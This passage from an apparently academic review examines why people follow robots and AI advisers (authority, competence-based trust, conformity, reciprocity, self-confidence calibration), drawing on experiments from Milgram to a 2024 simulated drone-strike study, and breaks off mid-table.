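In the upper sequence, the robot's authority leads people to believe it is competent, as when a customer takes its job in the store as a sign that it knows about wall plugs. Psychologists call an excessive form of this "authority bias", the tendency to think an opinion more accurate because an authority figure holds it. Despite its name, authority bias produces competence-based trust, though on poor grounds, because the person comes to believe the source is right. Only the lower sequence is deference, because there the person follows the robot's authority without needing to believe it is right.

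The test suggested for the pharmacy robot would distinguish the two sequences, because it removes people's belief in the robot's ability but leaves its standing unchanged. Many people probably follow for both reasons, and for them losing the belief should weaken the effect without removing it.

### A fire warden, a medical adviser and a supervisor

An office building's management makes a robot the fire warden. When the alarm sounds, the robot sends everyone down the east stairs, including an accountant who would have used the west stairs. She may trust its competence, assuming that its sensors have detected smoke to the west, or she may defer to its authority because wardens direct evacuations. Deferring is sensible even if the robot chose the stairs at random, because she can avoid a collision by going the same way as everyone else. The instruction itself gives her a reason to go east, just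 as a rule about driving on the left gives drivers a reason to keep left. *Authority, Conformity and Obedience* criticises the classic obedience studies for treating submission to legitimate authority as irrational, and the accountant's case shows why it need not be.

A patient plans to take his blood-pressure tablet in the evening, but a clinic's robot advises him to take it in the morning. If he now thinks the morning is better because he expects a clinic's robot to give sound advice, he trusts its competence, like the visitor to the hospital pharmacy. If he still thinks the evening is better but changes the time because the robot told him to, he is deferring to it even though it has only given advice. Asking him which time he thinks works better would help distinguish the two. Unlike the fire warden's instruction, the robot's advice is not in itself a reason to act, so if it has no medical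 grounds, he gains nothing by following it.

In a warehouse, a robot supervisor tells a worker to load the light boxes first. He is sure that this will take longer, but he does it because supervisors decide the order of loading. This is the clearest case of deference, since he acts against an opinion he still holds. He would still refuse to stack boxes where they might fall on someone, because that is outside the supervisor's authority. But if he obeys only because the robot reports disobedience to the personnel department, French and Raven would call its power coercive. He would be avoiding a penalty, and would load the boxes his own way once the robot stopped reporting.

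Himma (2024) argues in *The Nature of Authority* that only instructions backed by a threat of sanctions are authoritative. Milgram's experimenter had no sanctions to impose, though some participants may have thought he did, as Blass's students suspected. It is still useful to distinguish fear of penalties from deference when explaining why people follow a robot, because a worker who fears a penalty needs protection from it, and that protection would change nothing for one who defers.

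### Whose authority the person obeys

All three robots got their positions from someone else. Himma holds that authoritative instructions come from "personal beings" who claim a right to give them under a system that people accept. If he is right, and a robot isn't such a being, the warden only relays the authority of the building's management, and the supervisor that of the employer. A worker who obeys the robot because his employer put it there is obeying his employer, though people can still treat the machine itself as the one in charge.

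This also changes whose competence matters. The accountant may learn that the robot warden has no sensors and only reads out a written evacuation plan. If she keeps following the robot, she might be deferring to its position or trusting the fire-safety engineer who wrote the plan.

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell when the experimenter was absent, even though his instructions remained. In the standard version with an audible learner, 25 of 40 people reached 450 volts. When the experimenter left the room after giving his instructions, 9 of 40 did, and when he left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did.

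In another version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter was called away and put an apparent fellow participant in charge of choosing the voltage. This is the nearest human equivalent of a robot with borrowed authority, because the person had no rank or expertise, and 11 of 20 people obeyed him fully. When the fellow participant had not been put in charge and only suggested voltages, 4 of 20 did. Borrowed authority may not account for the difference, because the groups were small and Haslam and colleagues think the lack of a clear direction probably explains the lower figure. They suggest that earlier writers may have overestimated the importance of legitimacy in Milgram's experiments.

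A researcher who introduces a robot to participants is in a similar position to Milgram's experimenter. Participants may follow the robot because they think the researcher wants them to, whether the robot gives orders, as in experiments that put robots in charge, or only advice. To test for this, the researcher could tell half of the participants, before they meet the robot, that the study needs their own best decisions and that ignoring the robot is as useful to the study as following it. If those participants thought the robot just as able as the others did but reversed their decisions much less often, some of the others had probably been deferring to the researcher.

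## Other reasons for going along with a robot

Evidence that people were not deferring to a robot does not prove that they believed in its competence, because they may have had another motive. Suppose that 100 customers swap their wall plugs on the store robot's recommendation. Forty do so because they believe in its ability, 20 because they defer to its role, and 40 for some other reason, such as politeness. If we learn that a customer wasn't deferring, the chance that she believed in the robot rises from 40% to only 50%. If we learn instead that she doubted its ability, the chance that she was deferring rises from 20% to about 33%.

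### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists often divide the reasons for going along with others into two kinds, following a distinction Deutsch and Gerard made in 1955. Under informational influence, people take others' views as evidence of what is true. Under normative influence, they go along to be accepted, be polite or avoid friction.

Competence-based trust is a form of informational influence, but people can also learn from robots they think are no better than themselves. Suppose a customer and three robots each choose correctly between two packets 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If only one robot were there and it chose the other packet, she would have no reason to switch, but if all three choose it, it is the right one 69% of the time. She should then switch, even though she rates each robot's ability as equal to her own.

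Deference to authority fits neither kind neatly. It isn't informational, because someone who defers does not treat the recommendation as evidence. Whether it is normative depends on the definition. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes normative conformity as conforming to others' expectations, which would include the warehouse worker who loads the light boxes first because supervisors expect to be obeyed. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) ties it to a desire for social acceptance, which the worker may not feel. He might obey even when nobody could see him, while someone who wanted only to be accepted would have no reason to.

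### Conforming to a group of robots

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the best-known evidence of normative influence. Participants had to say which of three lines was the same length as another, and when alone they were right 99% of the time. After a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants gave it too in 37% of rounds. The right answer was obvious, so they had little to learn from the actors.

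Adults seem to feel less of this pressure from robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used Asch's task and found that adults yielded to human peers but resisted a group of robots. Children aged 7 to 9 did conform, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots', according to Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure*. *Adults still can't resist* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) replies that people are more likely to meet a robot in a group made up mostly of humans, and that a social robot can induce normative conformity in adults.

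Salomons and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments with robots had failed because the right answers were too obvious. They had 30 people play a game with three small snowman-shaped robots, in which each player chose the picture that best fitted a word such as "irony". Half of the participants saw the robots' first choices before making their own final choice. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose a different picture from the participant. In those rounds, participants who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' picture 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not see them and could only have matched the robots by chance.

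Most of this conformity looks informational. In one round, every participant chose the same picture at first, and nobody switched, although the robots were just as unanimous. After a switch that proved wrong, participants switched in only 29% of the next such rounds, compared with 55% after a switch that proved right. When the researchers asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices said the robots were smarter or that a group is more often right, and nobody mentioned peer pressure.

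However, people may not like to admit that they gave in to toy robots. When asked separately about pressure, the participants who saw the robots' choices averaged 2.73 out of 5, against 1.6 for the others, and those with higher scores switched more often (r = 0.63). Salomons and colleagues interpret high scores as more pressure. They describe the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", which would reverse the result, but this is probably a slip. In a later paper, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Sebo and colleagues (2021) conclude that robots cause both normative and informational conformity.

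A single robot can also persuade people by arguing. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong answer. All the students had already produced evidence for the right answer, but 14 accepted the robot's, three immediately and 11 after a debate. During the debate, the students seemed to become less certain and to trust the robot's information more, which suggests informational influence. Some may have agreed just to end the argument, and asking each student for a private answer afterwards would help to identify them.

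### Returning a favour

People tend to take more advice from someone who has taken theirs. This reciprocity differs from trust in a robot's competence. A robot that keeps taking a person's advice may seem unsure of itself, so that person should follow it less if they are judging its competence, but more if they are returning the favour.

*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) reports a test of this with 50 adults. Two red dots flashed one after the other on a touch screen, between 8 and 16 cm apart, and the participant tapped where a third dot would reproduce the distance. The participant then saw a partner's estimate and gave a final answer anywhere between that estimate and their own. Half of the participants believed their partner was a computer, and the others believed it was iCub, a humanoid robot that had greeted them in another room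 before the experiment. The same algorithm produced the estimates for both groups, with an average error of about 10% of the distance, compared with 20% for the participants. Participants received no feedback on accuracy.

In the first stage, participants moved 35% of the way towards the robot's estimates and 26% of the way towards the computer's (p = 0.047). They then took turns with their partner to make the final decision. The partner moved on average 64% of the way towards the participant's estimate in one block of trials and 18% in another. The table shows how participants' behaviour changed from the first stage. Error is a share of the true distance, and influence is the weight of advice, from 0 to 1.

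| Partner | Partner's behaviour | Change in error of first estimates | Change in influence on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Gives way a lot | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Computer | Gives way little | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Robot | Gives way a lot | +0.02 | Not significant |
| Robot | Gives way little | Not significant | Not significant |

People who worked with the computer learned from its estimates and followed it more. When the robot gave way a lot, people's own first estimates became less accurate and moved further from the robot's, as if they had stopped learning from it. People also rated themselves as more accurate relative to their partner when the partner gave way more. Yet their final answers, which they knew the robot could see, still moved just as far towards the robot's. Zonca and colleagues infer that people lost confidence in the robot but didn't want to show it.

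This result is interesting because participants' following stayed the same while the belief behind it seems to have weakened. It is weaker evidence of reciprocity. People follow a human partner more when that partner gives way a lot than when the partner gives way little, but participants did not do this with the robot. The difference was slightly in the other direction (p = 0.093). At most, they declined to punish the robot for agreeing with them. The researchers had also told participants that the robot could see their first estimates, so the experiment did not compare private answers with public ones. But participants gave those estimates before seeing the robot's, so a change in their first estimates would not have looked like a snub.

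If people were being considerate to the robot to keep its goodwill, they should have stopped once they no longer needed it. To test this, Zonca and colleagues ended the experiment with 11 decisions that participants knew would be their last. Influence fell by 0.034 with the robot (p = 0.014) and by a non-significant 0.016 with the computer, but the difference between these falls was not significant (p = 0.354). These statistics do not support the claim, made in Zonca and Sciutti's summary of the research in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021), that people hid their distrust if they expected to meet the robot again.

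A comparison with human partners also suggests that competence mattered more than courtesy when people followed the robot. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, added 25 people who did the first stage with what they believed was another participant. Participants who rated themselves further above a robot (β = −0.53) or a computer (β = −0.45) followed it less. With a supposed human partner, the ratings did not predict influence (β = 0.14, not significant), as one would expect if people were partly being polite. However, the robot was out of sight during the task, and a robot in the room might receive more courtesy.

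### Liking the robot and feeling noticed by it

A customer may take the 8 mm plugs because the robot has been friendly and she wants to please it. Liking the robot can also lead her to assume that it is good at its job, in which case she takes the plugs because she believes in its competence.

The robotic-dog experiment by Manor and colleagues is the closest test of how a robot's attentiveness combines with its skill. The dog's attentiveness made up for its poor search record. The researchers had told the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, so it had little authority.

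Converted to partial eta squared, the interaction between competence and attentiveness, F(1,76) = 4.61, accounts for about 6% of the variation in how many of the dog's wrong puzzle answers students copied, a modest effect. The key comparison, between the attentive and aloof versions of the incompetent dog, only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05). The students' interviews followed the same pattern as their copying:

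| Dog's search record | Dog's manner | Wrong answers copied | Students expressing high trust in its ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Attentive | Similar to the next two groups | 72% |
| Good | Aloof | Similar | 68% |
| Poor | Attentive | Similar | 68% |
| Poor | Aloof | Fewer | 30% |

The experiment does not show whether the dog's attentiveness led students to copy it directly or by making it seem more able. Attentiveness raised their scores for affective trust, a feeling of closeness and support, from 2.4 to 3.5 out of 7, while the dog's search record had no significant effect on these scores. Attentiveness also raised their belief in the dog's reliability, which supports the second explanation. But the students filled in both scales after the puzzles, so those who had copied the dog may have rated it highly to justify copying it.

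Questions of taste have no correct answer, so they separate liking a robot from believing in its competence better than factual questions do. Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018), in *Mind in the Machine*, had 49 students choose between clothing designs and between price tags with different discounts. A small robot then disagreed with seven of their ten choices in each task. When the robot displayed emotions, students changed their clothing choices more often, but they did not change their discount choices more often. This suggests that a robot's apparent feelings can sway people where its skill hardly matters. The evidence is fragile, because the effect on clothing choices was no longer significant in an analysis of 34 students that controlled for their prior expectations of the robot.

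### Having someone else to blame

A handyman buying wall plugs for a client might take the 8 mm ones a robot recommends so that he can blame the store if the shelf falls down. He may do this even if he is sure that his own choice was better. Unlike someone who defers, he doesn't think the robot has any right to direct him, and he would ignore it if nobody would ever ask him about the plugs. But the client is more likely to accept his excuse if the robot has a good reputation or an official role, so he could appear to care about its competence or authority.

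Earlier research cited by Zonca and colleagues found that people who work with others tend to underestimate their own responsibility when things go wrong. It is therefore plausible that people follow a robot partly to share the blame, but Zonca and colleagues' length-judging task could not reveal this motive because a participant's mistakes harmed nobody else. An experimenter could test for it by telling some participants that they alone will have to explain the outcome, and others that the robot's recommendation will appear in the record. If people want to share the blame, the second group should follow the robot more, even if both groups rate its ability the same.

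### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants may also follow a robot because they have guessed that the study is about following robots and want to help it succeed. Psychologists call this the good-subject effect. It differs from deferring to the researcher because participants may be acting on their own guess rather than on anything the researcher said. Manor and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could have influenced their interviews, and tried to limit it by telling students that all responses were valuable. It could also have influenced the puzzle results, because students had to wait for the dog's recommendation before answering, which might have implied that they should use it.

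Other procedures contain similar hints. Lefkeli and colleagues asked for a second choice only when the robot had disagreed, which may have suggested that a change was welcome. In the length-judging task, participants could move towards their partner's estimate but not away from it, so even careless second taps counted as influence. Zonca and colleagues told people that their pay depended on accuracy, which gave them a reason to ignore any such hints, although everyone eventually received the full 15 euros.

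### Telling the motives apart

The table below shows what to expect if each motive acts alone. A private change of mind means the person would still give the robot's answer later, alone and anonymously. Varying whether people are watched is a promising test, because being watched should matter little to people who believe in the robot but a great deal to those who are being polite. Neither Zonca and colleagues nor Manor and colleagues varied who could see the answers. A researcher could let some participants answer out of the robot's sight, and others where neither the robot nor the researcher could link the answer to them.

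| Motive | Does the robot's skill matter? | Does its role matter? | Does being watched matter? | Private change of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence-based trust | Yes | Only as evidence of skill | No | Yes |
| Deference to authority | Little | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Normative conformity | No | Little | Yes, by the robot or group | No |
| Reciprocity | No; its earlier concessions matter | No | Yes, by the robot | No |
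| Liking or felt attention | Little | No | Perhaps, by the robot | Sometimes |
| Shifting responsibility | Only if it makes a better excuse | Only if it makes a better excuse | Yes, by whoever assigns blame | No |
| Helping the experimenter | No | Only as a hint of what the study is about | Yes, by the researcher | No |

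## Weighing one's own ability against the machine's

Whether a customer has reason to switch from her own choice to a robot's depends on how competent she thinks the robot is compared with herself. If she thinks the store's robot is mediocre at choosing wall plugs but that she is worse, she should take the packet it recommends. A builder who thinks the same robot is excellent should keep his own packet if he thinks he is even better. Someone who knew only how they rated the robot would expect the builder to switch and the customer not to.

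### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994 the human-factors researchers John Lee and Neville Moray built an account of automation on this comparison. They proposed that operators leave a machine in charge when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual skill, and take over when the reverse is true. What matters is a difference:

trust in the automation − self-confidence at the manual task

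Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could control each part by hand instead. After a fault, operators' trust changed over several trials rather than all at once. A statistical model that followed trust and self-confidence over time accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers, and it still worked when Lee changed the faults. The model also gave each operator a standing bias for or against automatic control, which matched their general attitude to automation, so those percentages don't reflect the comparison between trust and self-confidence alone.

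Whether people use a machine can also affect how much they trust it. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it, so his trust has little chance to recover. Another who leaves the controller on sees it work and trusts it more. Lee and See suggest that a small initial difference in trust can therefore lead one operator to fully manual control and another to fully automatic control. This should happen less with a robot that gives advice, because people see its recommendations even when they reject them, although they also need to find out which were right.

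Trust alone predicts the use of automation poorly. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and use and found only a small correlation overall. In her own experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it more relative to their self-confidence, both in a simulated warehouse and when looking for hostile ships. Their use also depended on how demanding they found the task, which is consistent with busy people using automation to save effort. Patton notes an exception from 2019, in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still used it some of the time. She attributes this to individual differences, but people may also have been surer of themselves on some decisions than on others.

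### When a disagreement favours the robot

Lee and Moray's difference between trust and self-confidence describes what operators do. Simple probability gives a rule for what a person should do when she chooses between two options and cares only about being right.

Suppose that one of two packets of wall plugs is correct and that, before anyone chooses, each is equally likely to be. The customer picks the correct one with probability h and the robot does so with probability r, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways. Either the robot is right and she is wrong, which has probability r(1 − h), or she is right and the robot is wrong, which has probability h(1 − r). Once they have disagreed, the chance that the robot is right is the first of these as a share of the total:

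P(robot right | disagreement) = r(1 − h) ÷ [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

This exceeds one half only if r(1 − h) is greater than h(1 − r). Multiplying out gives r − rh > h − rh, and so r > h. She should switch if the robot is better than she is, however good or bad they both are.

If she is right 65% of the time and the robot 80%, the probability that only the robot is right is 0.28, and the probability that only she is right is 0.13. The robot is therefore right in 0.28 ÷ 0.41, or about 68%, of their disagreements. If the robot only guesses, it is right in 35% of them, and she should keep her own packet. The last two rows of the table show the customer with the mediocre robot and the builder with the excellent one.

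| Person right (h) | Robot right (r) | Robot right when they disagree | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | No difference |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.32 | No |

The rule has the same form as Lee and Moray's difference if abilities are expressed as log odds:

log odds that the robot is right = log[r ÷ (1 − r)] − log[h ÷ (1 − h)]

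The first term corresponds to trust and the second to self-confidence. On this scale, equal gaps in percentage points don't count equally. If the customer is right 55% of the time and the robot 65%, the robot is right in 60% of their disagreements. If the customer is right 85% of the time and the robot 95%, the robot is right in 77% of them.

The customer can apply the rule only to her own estimates of h and r. If she is right 65% of the time but thinks she is guessing, she has good reason, as far as she can tell, to follow a robot that is right 60% of the time. She will be right less often if she follows it, but she will still be following it because she trusts its competence.

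### What shared errors change

A customer and a robot may make the same mistakes, for instance because both go by a misleading label on the packet. Let s be the probability that both are wrong. The robot alone is then right with probability (1 − h) − s, and the customer alone with probability (1 − r) − s, so the rule becomes:

P(robot right | disagreement) = [(1 − h) − s] ÷ [(1 − h) + (1 − r) − 2s]

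The robot is still more likely to be right in a disagreement only when r is greater than h, because s is subtracted equally from the person's and the robot's chances of error. But shared errors make the remaining disagreements more one-sided. With h at 0.65 and r at 0.80, independent errors give an s of 0.07, and the robot is right in 68% of disagreements. If s is 0.15, they disagree less often, but the robot is right in 80% of disagreements. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because the chance that a shared answer is correct falls from 88% to 80%.

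Shared errors matter more when several robots give advice. The customer had reason to follow three robots that were each no better than she was because their errors were independent. If they all run the same software and always make the same mistakes, they count as one robot, and she has no reason to switch to their answer.

An experiment with 270 people suggests that people and machines share errors. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 64% of the time without help, and the AI they later worked with was right on 80% of its questions. If their errors had been independent, participants and the AI would have disagreed on about 42% of questions. Where the AI served as an adviser, they disagreed on at most 31%. If the participants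 it advised were about as accurate as the rest, the AI was right in roughly three-quarters of the disagreements, compared with the 69% expected from independent errors.

### Ability in general and confidence in one answer

Someone who switches to a robot she rates below herself may still do so because she believes in its competence. The rule uses h, which is an average, and nobody is equally sure of every answer.

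Suppose the customer is right 80% of the time about brick walls and 50% of the time about plasterboard, where she can only guess. If she deals with each equally often, she is right 65% of the time overall. The robot is right 60% of the time on both, so she correctly rates it below herself. She should still switch to its answer whenever they disagree about plasterboard, because it is right more often than a guess, but never when they disagree about brick, because it is right in only 27% of those cases. With this policy, she switches in 53% of all disagreements and raises her accuracy from 65% to 70%. Someone who saw only her overall ratings might think she was deferring to the robot.

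People are more likely to switch to a machine's answer when they are unsure of their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an analysis of 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants, who had rated their confidence in each first answer from 1 to 5. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The odds of switching fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. The sample is small, and the researchers planned this analysis only after collecting the data.

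In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) gave 121 people short summaries of calls between company managers and analysts, and asked whether each company's shares would rise or fall over three days. Participants answered on a slider from −100 for a fall to +100 for a rise, and the distance from zero measured their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction, labelled at random as 51% or 80% accurate, and answered again. The table gives the share of disagreements with the AI in which participants switched their answer.

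| Confidence in first answer | AI labelled 51% accurate | AI labelled 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |

Both beliefs mattered, but the label made a significant difference only to people who were confident. Unsure people switched in fewer than half of the disagreements, though they should have responded strongly to the label, since an adviser that is right 80% of the time is far better than a guess. Perhaps they didn't believe it. The slider also exaggerates the effect of confidence, because moving 10 points towards the AI changes the prediction of someone who starts at +5 but not of someone who starts at +80.

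It is unclear whether people's beliefs about the machine's ability or about their own matter more. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people decide 7,200 times in total whether to accept an AI's output or act on their own when checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy drove their choices more than their self-confidence did. The paper is inconsistent about what self-confidence added. According to the abstract, it reduced delegation among people with the same beliefs about the AI, but according to the introduction, it no longer predicted delegation. In the share-price experiment, by contrast, the gap between confident and unsure answers (19 percentage points) was twice the gap between the two labels. Which belief matters more probably depends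 on how widely each varies in a given experiment.

### Advice from a person, a robot or a computer

In the length-judging task, one algorithm generated the estimates for the human, robot and computer partners. At the end, Zonca and colleagues also asked the 75 participants to rate their own accuracy and their partner's from 1 to 10. The table shows these ratings alongside how far participants moved towards their partner's estimates.

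| Partner | Own accuracy | Partner's accuracy | Movement towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.16 | 5.52 | 23% |
| Robot | 6.40 | 6.24 | 35% |
| Computer | 6.28 | 5.52 | 26% |

On average, participants rated themselves above a partner that was twice as accurate. They could also move part of the way, so the rule for two options doesn't apply directly. If two people's errors are independent and neither tends to overshoot or undershoot, the best compromise gives the partner this weight:

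weight on partner = own error² ÷ (own error² + partner's error²)

If a participant's error is 20% of the true length and the robot's is 10%, the ideal weight on the robot's advice is 0.80. Even a participant who thought the robot was only as accurate as they were should have moved halfway toward its estimate. People with the robot rated it almost equal to themselves but moved only about a third of the way, so they gave its advice too little weight even by their own ratings.

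Participants moved about 4 percentage points less toward the robot's recommendations for each extra point by which they rated themselves above it. But they gave their ratings after the task, and those who had moved a long way may have rated the robot highly to be consistent. The ratings also don't establish why the robot had more influence than the other partners. Its rating was the highest of the three, but the differences between partners were not statistically significant, and with 25 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

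The robot's advantage in influence was largest at the start, when participants knew least about their partner. The researchers estimated that influence began at 36% for the robot, 24% for the computer and 21% for the human, and ended at 34%, 28% and 25%. The size of the first disagreement may have affected how much participants were influenced later. Among participants whose first estimate was far from their partner's, those with the robot later moved about 15 percentage points further toward their partner's estimates than those with the computer or the human. Where the first estimates were close, influence did not differ significantly between partners. A large gap shows that somebody is wrong but not who, and Zonca and colleagues think that participants blamed themselves when their partner was a robot, but blamed their partner when it was a person or a computer. This analysis splits each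 group of 25 in half, so it is suggestive at best.

### How well people judge their own ability

People's confidence in their own ability can be a poor guide to whether they should rely on a machine. Patton describes a 1995 study by Riley in which self-confidence influenced people's use of automation but was not an accurate measure of their competence. Their accuracy without the automation did not correlate with how much they used it.

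Researchers call self-confidence well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about 80 right. While working with the AI, 226 of Li and colleagues' 270 participants reported more confidence than their accuracy justified. Before working with the AI, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this weak correlation disappeared once they had worked with it.

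Help from an AI can make it harder for people to judge their own ability, because good work no longer shows whether they or the AI was responsible for it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, on reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The usual tendency for the weakest performers to overrate themselves most, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, weakened or disappeared when people had the AI's help.

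People sometimes underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question test and did slightly better than they expected. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions and those who had used it by 0.53, but the differences among the study's conditions were not significant. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves seems to depend on the task, so a self-rating in one experiment doesn't necessarily show that someone is modest or conceited.

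People are also slow to correct their beliefs about the machine. Biswas and colleagues' participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 percentage points higher they estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

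### Changing how people rate themselves and the machine

If people decide whether to follow a robot by comparing its ability with their own, an experimenter should be able to influence that decision by changing their opinion of either one. This is difficult because most things that change people's opinion of the robot also change their opinion of themselves.

In a study by Li and colleagues, an AI showed a confidence level with each prediction, 80% on average. Participants' confidence in their own first answers moved towards this figure, and it was still closer to it than at the start in a final stage without the AI. This happened even to people who had only watched the AI make decisions. Participants' accuracy didn't change, so the shift worsened calibration for the many who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. Among people the AI advised, those with worse calibration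 more often ignored it when it was right (r = 0.34), but were also less often misled when it was wrong (r = −0.23). Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, and in the final stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

Receiving advice can raise people's ratings of their confidence in both the machine and themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of reading a plan by an AI. Those who asked for the plan tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves beforehand, as Lee and Moray would predict. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not, and the advice increased both kinds of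 confidence. The increase was not entirely justified, because the researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan and people who relied on the plans tended to miss it. Ratings given after an experiment may therefore be partly a result of following the advice, so researchers who want to explain why people follow it should ask for ratings first.

Patton cites research by Moray and colleagues in which operators had more confidence in themselves if they did the task by hand before using the automation. In the same work, the machine's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite a study by Chong and colleagues in which a less accurate AI also lowered people's confidence in themselves, because the joint decisions went wrong more often and people blamed themselves. If people lose confidence in themselves as well as in a robot, its poor performance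 could change how they compare the two less than one would expect.

Takayanagi and colleagues changed people's self-confidence without changing the machine. They rewrote each company summary in a positive, neutral or negative tone while keeping the facts the same, and people felt surer of their predictions after the positive and negative versions. The researchers estimate that perfect control over self-confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. This figure is a relative change in how often people switch to the AI's answer. When the AI was right, unsure people switched 41.2% of the time and confident people 27.9%, a relative difference of 48%. But when the AI was wrong, unsure people switched 43.2% of the time. Lowering people's confidence would make them follow good and bad advice alike, so the method helps only if somebody already knows which advice is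 bad.

Other interventions, called cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think before they accept advice. One common version withholds the machine's recommendation until the person has committed to an answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explaining the recommendation does. But the paper also cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

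Experiments that count reversals already contain a forcing function, because participants must decide before the robot does. They may therefore underestimate how often people would follow a robot that spoke first. Committing to an answer gives a person a chance to notice how sure she is, which helps her compare herself with the robot, but it also gives her a position to defend. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people using an AI to diagnose their own symptoms and found that their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them but on average barely fell when it disagreed. If the customer is right 65% of the time and the robot 80%, agreement should raise her confidence in her own choice to 88% and disagreement should lower it to 32%, so disagreement should change her confidence more.

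## The drone experiment that asked people to rate themselves and the robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a robot advised people on simulated drone strikes. In the second, participants rated both their own ability and the robot's. If people compare the two before following a machine, these ratings should help explain why they followed it. The researchers wanted the decisions to feel grave, but they did not intend the task to resemble how armed forces identify targets.

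### One trial

The participant controls a simulated drone that visits 12 destinations, each occupied by either enemies or civilian allies. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appear one after another for 650 milliseconds each. Four are marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde (~), meaning allies. One of the photographs then reappears without its symbol and stays on the screen, and the participant has to remember which symbol it had.

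The participant first chooses "enemy" or "ally" and rates their confidence from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The robot then gives its own answer about which symbol was in the photograph. The participant chooses again, gives a second confidence rating, and hears the robot agree or disagree once more. Finally, they fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot agrees with the participant's first decision in six trials and disagrees in the other six, regardless of what the photographs show or whether that decision was right. Participants don't know this, and nobody tells them during the task whether they or the robot chose correctly.

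Before the trials, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing would also lead to civilian deaths. They introduced the robot as a partner that would give an independent assessment. The robot said that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the participant would make the final decisions. In a practice trial, it agreed with the participant's answer.

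### The participants and the robots

In Experiment 1, 135 undergraduates did the task in a laboratory with RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 m tall with a moving body and a face projected from inside its head. The robot stood in the room with 66 of them, and the other 69 saw an animated version of the same size on a screen. Both versions turned towards the photographs as if watching them, gestured, and reacted to the participant's decisions. According to *Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement of the results, these reactions included "I hope you are right" and "Thank you for changing your mind."

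Experiment 2 took place online with 423 American adults, who were on average about twice as old as the participants in Experiment 1. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three virtual robots. The first was the animated humanoid from Experiment 1. The second was a box-like machine with cameras. It spoke the same lines but had no face or gestures. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but then showed its verdicts silently in a text box and did not react to the participant's choices.

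### How often participants changed their decisions

| Result | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
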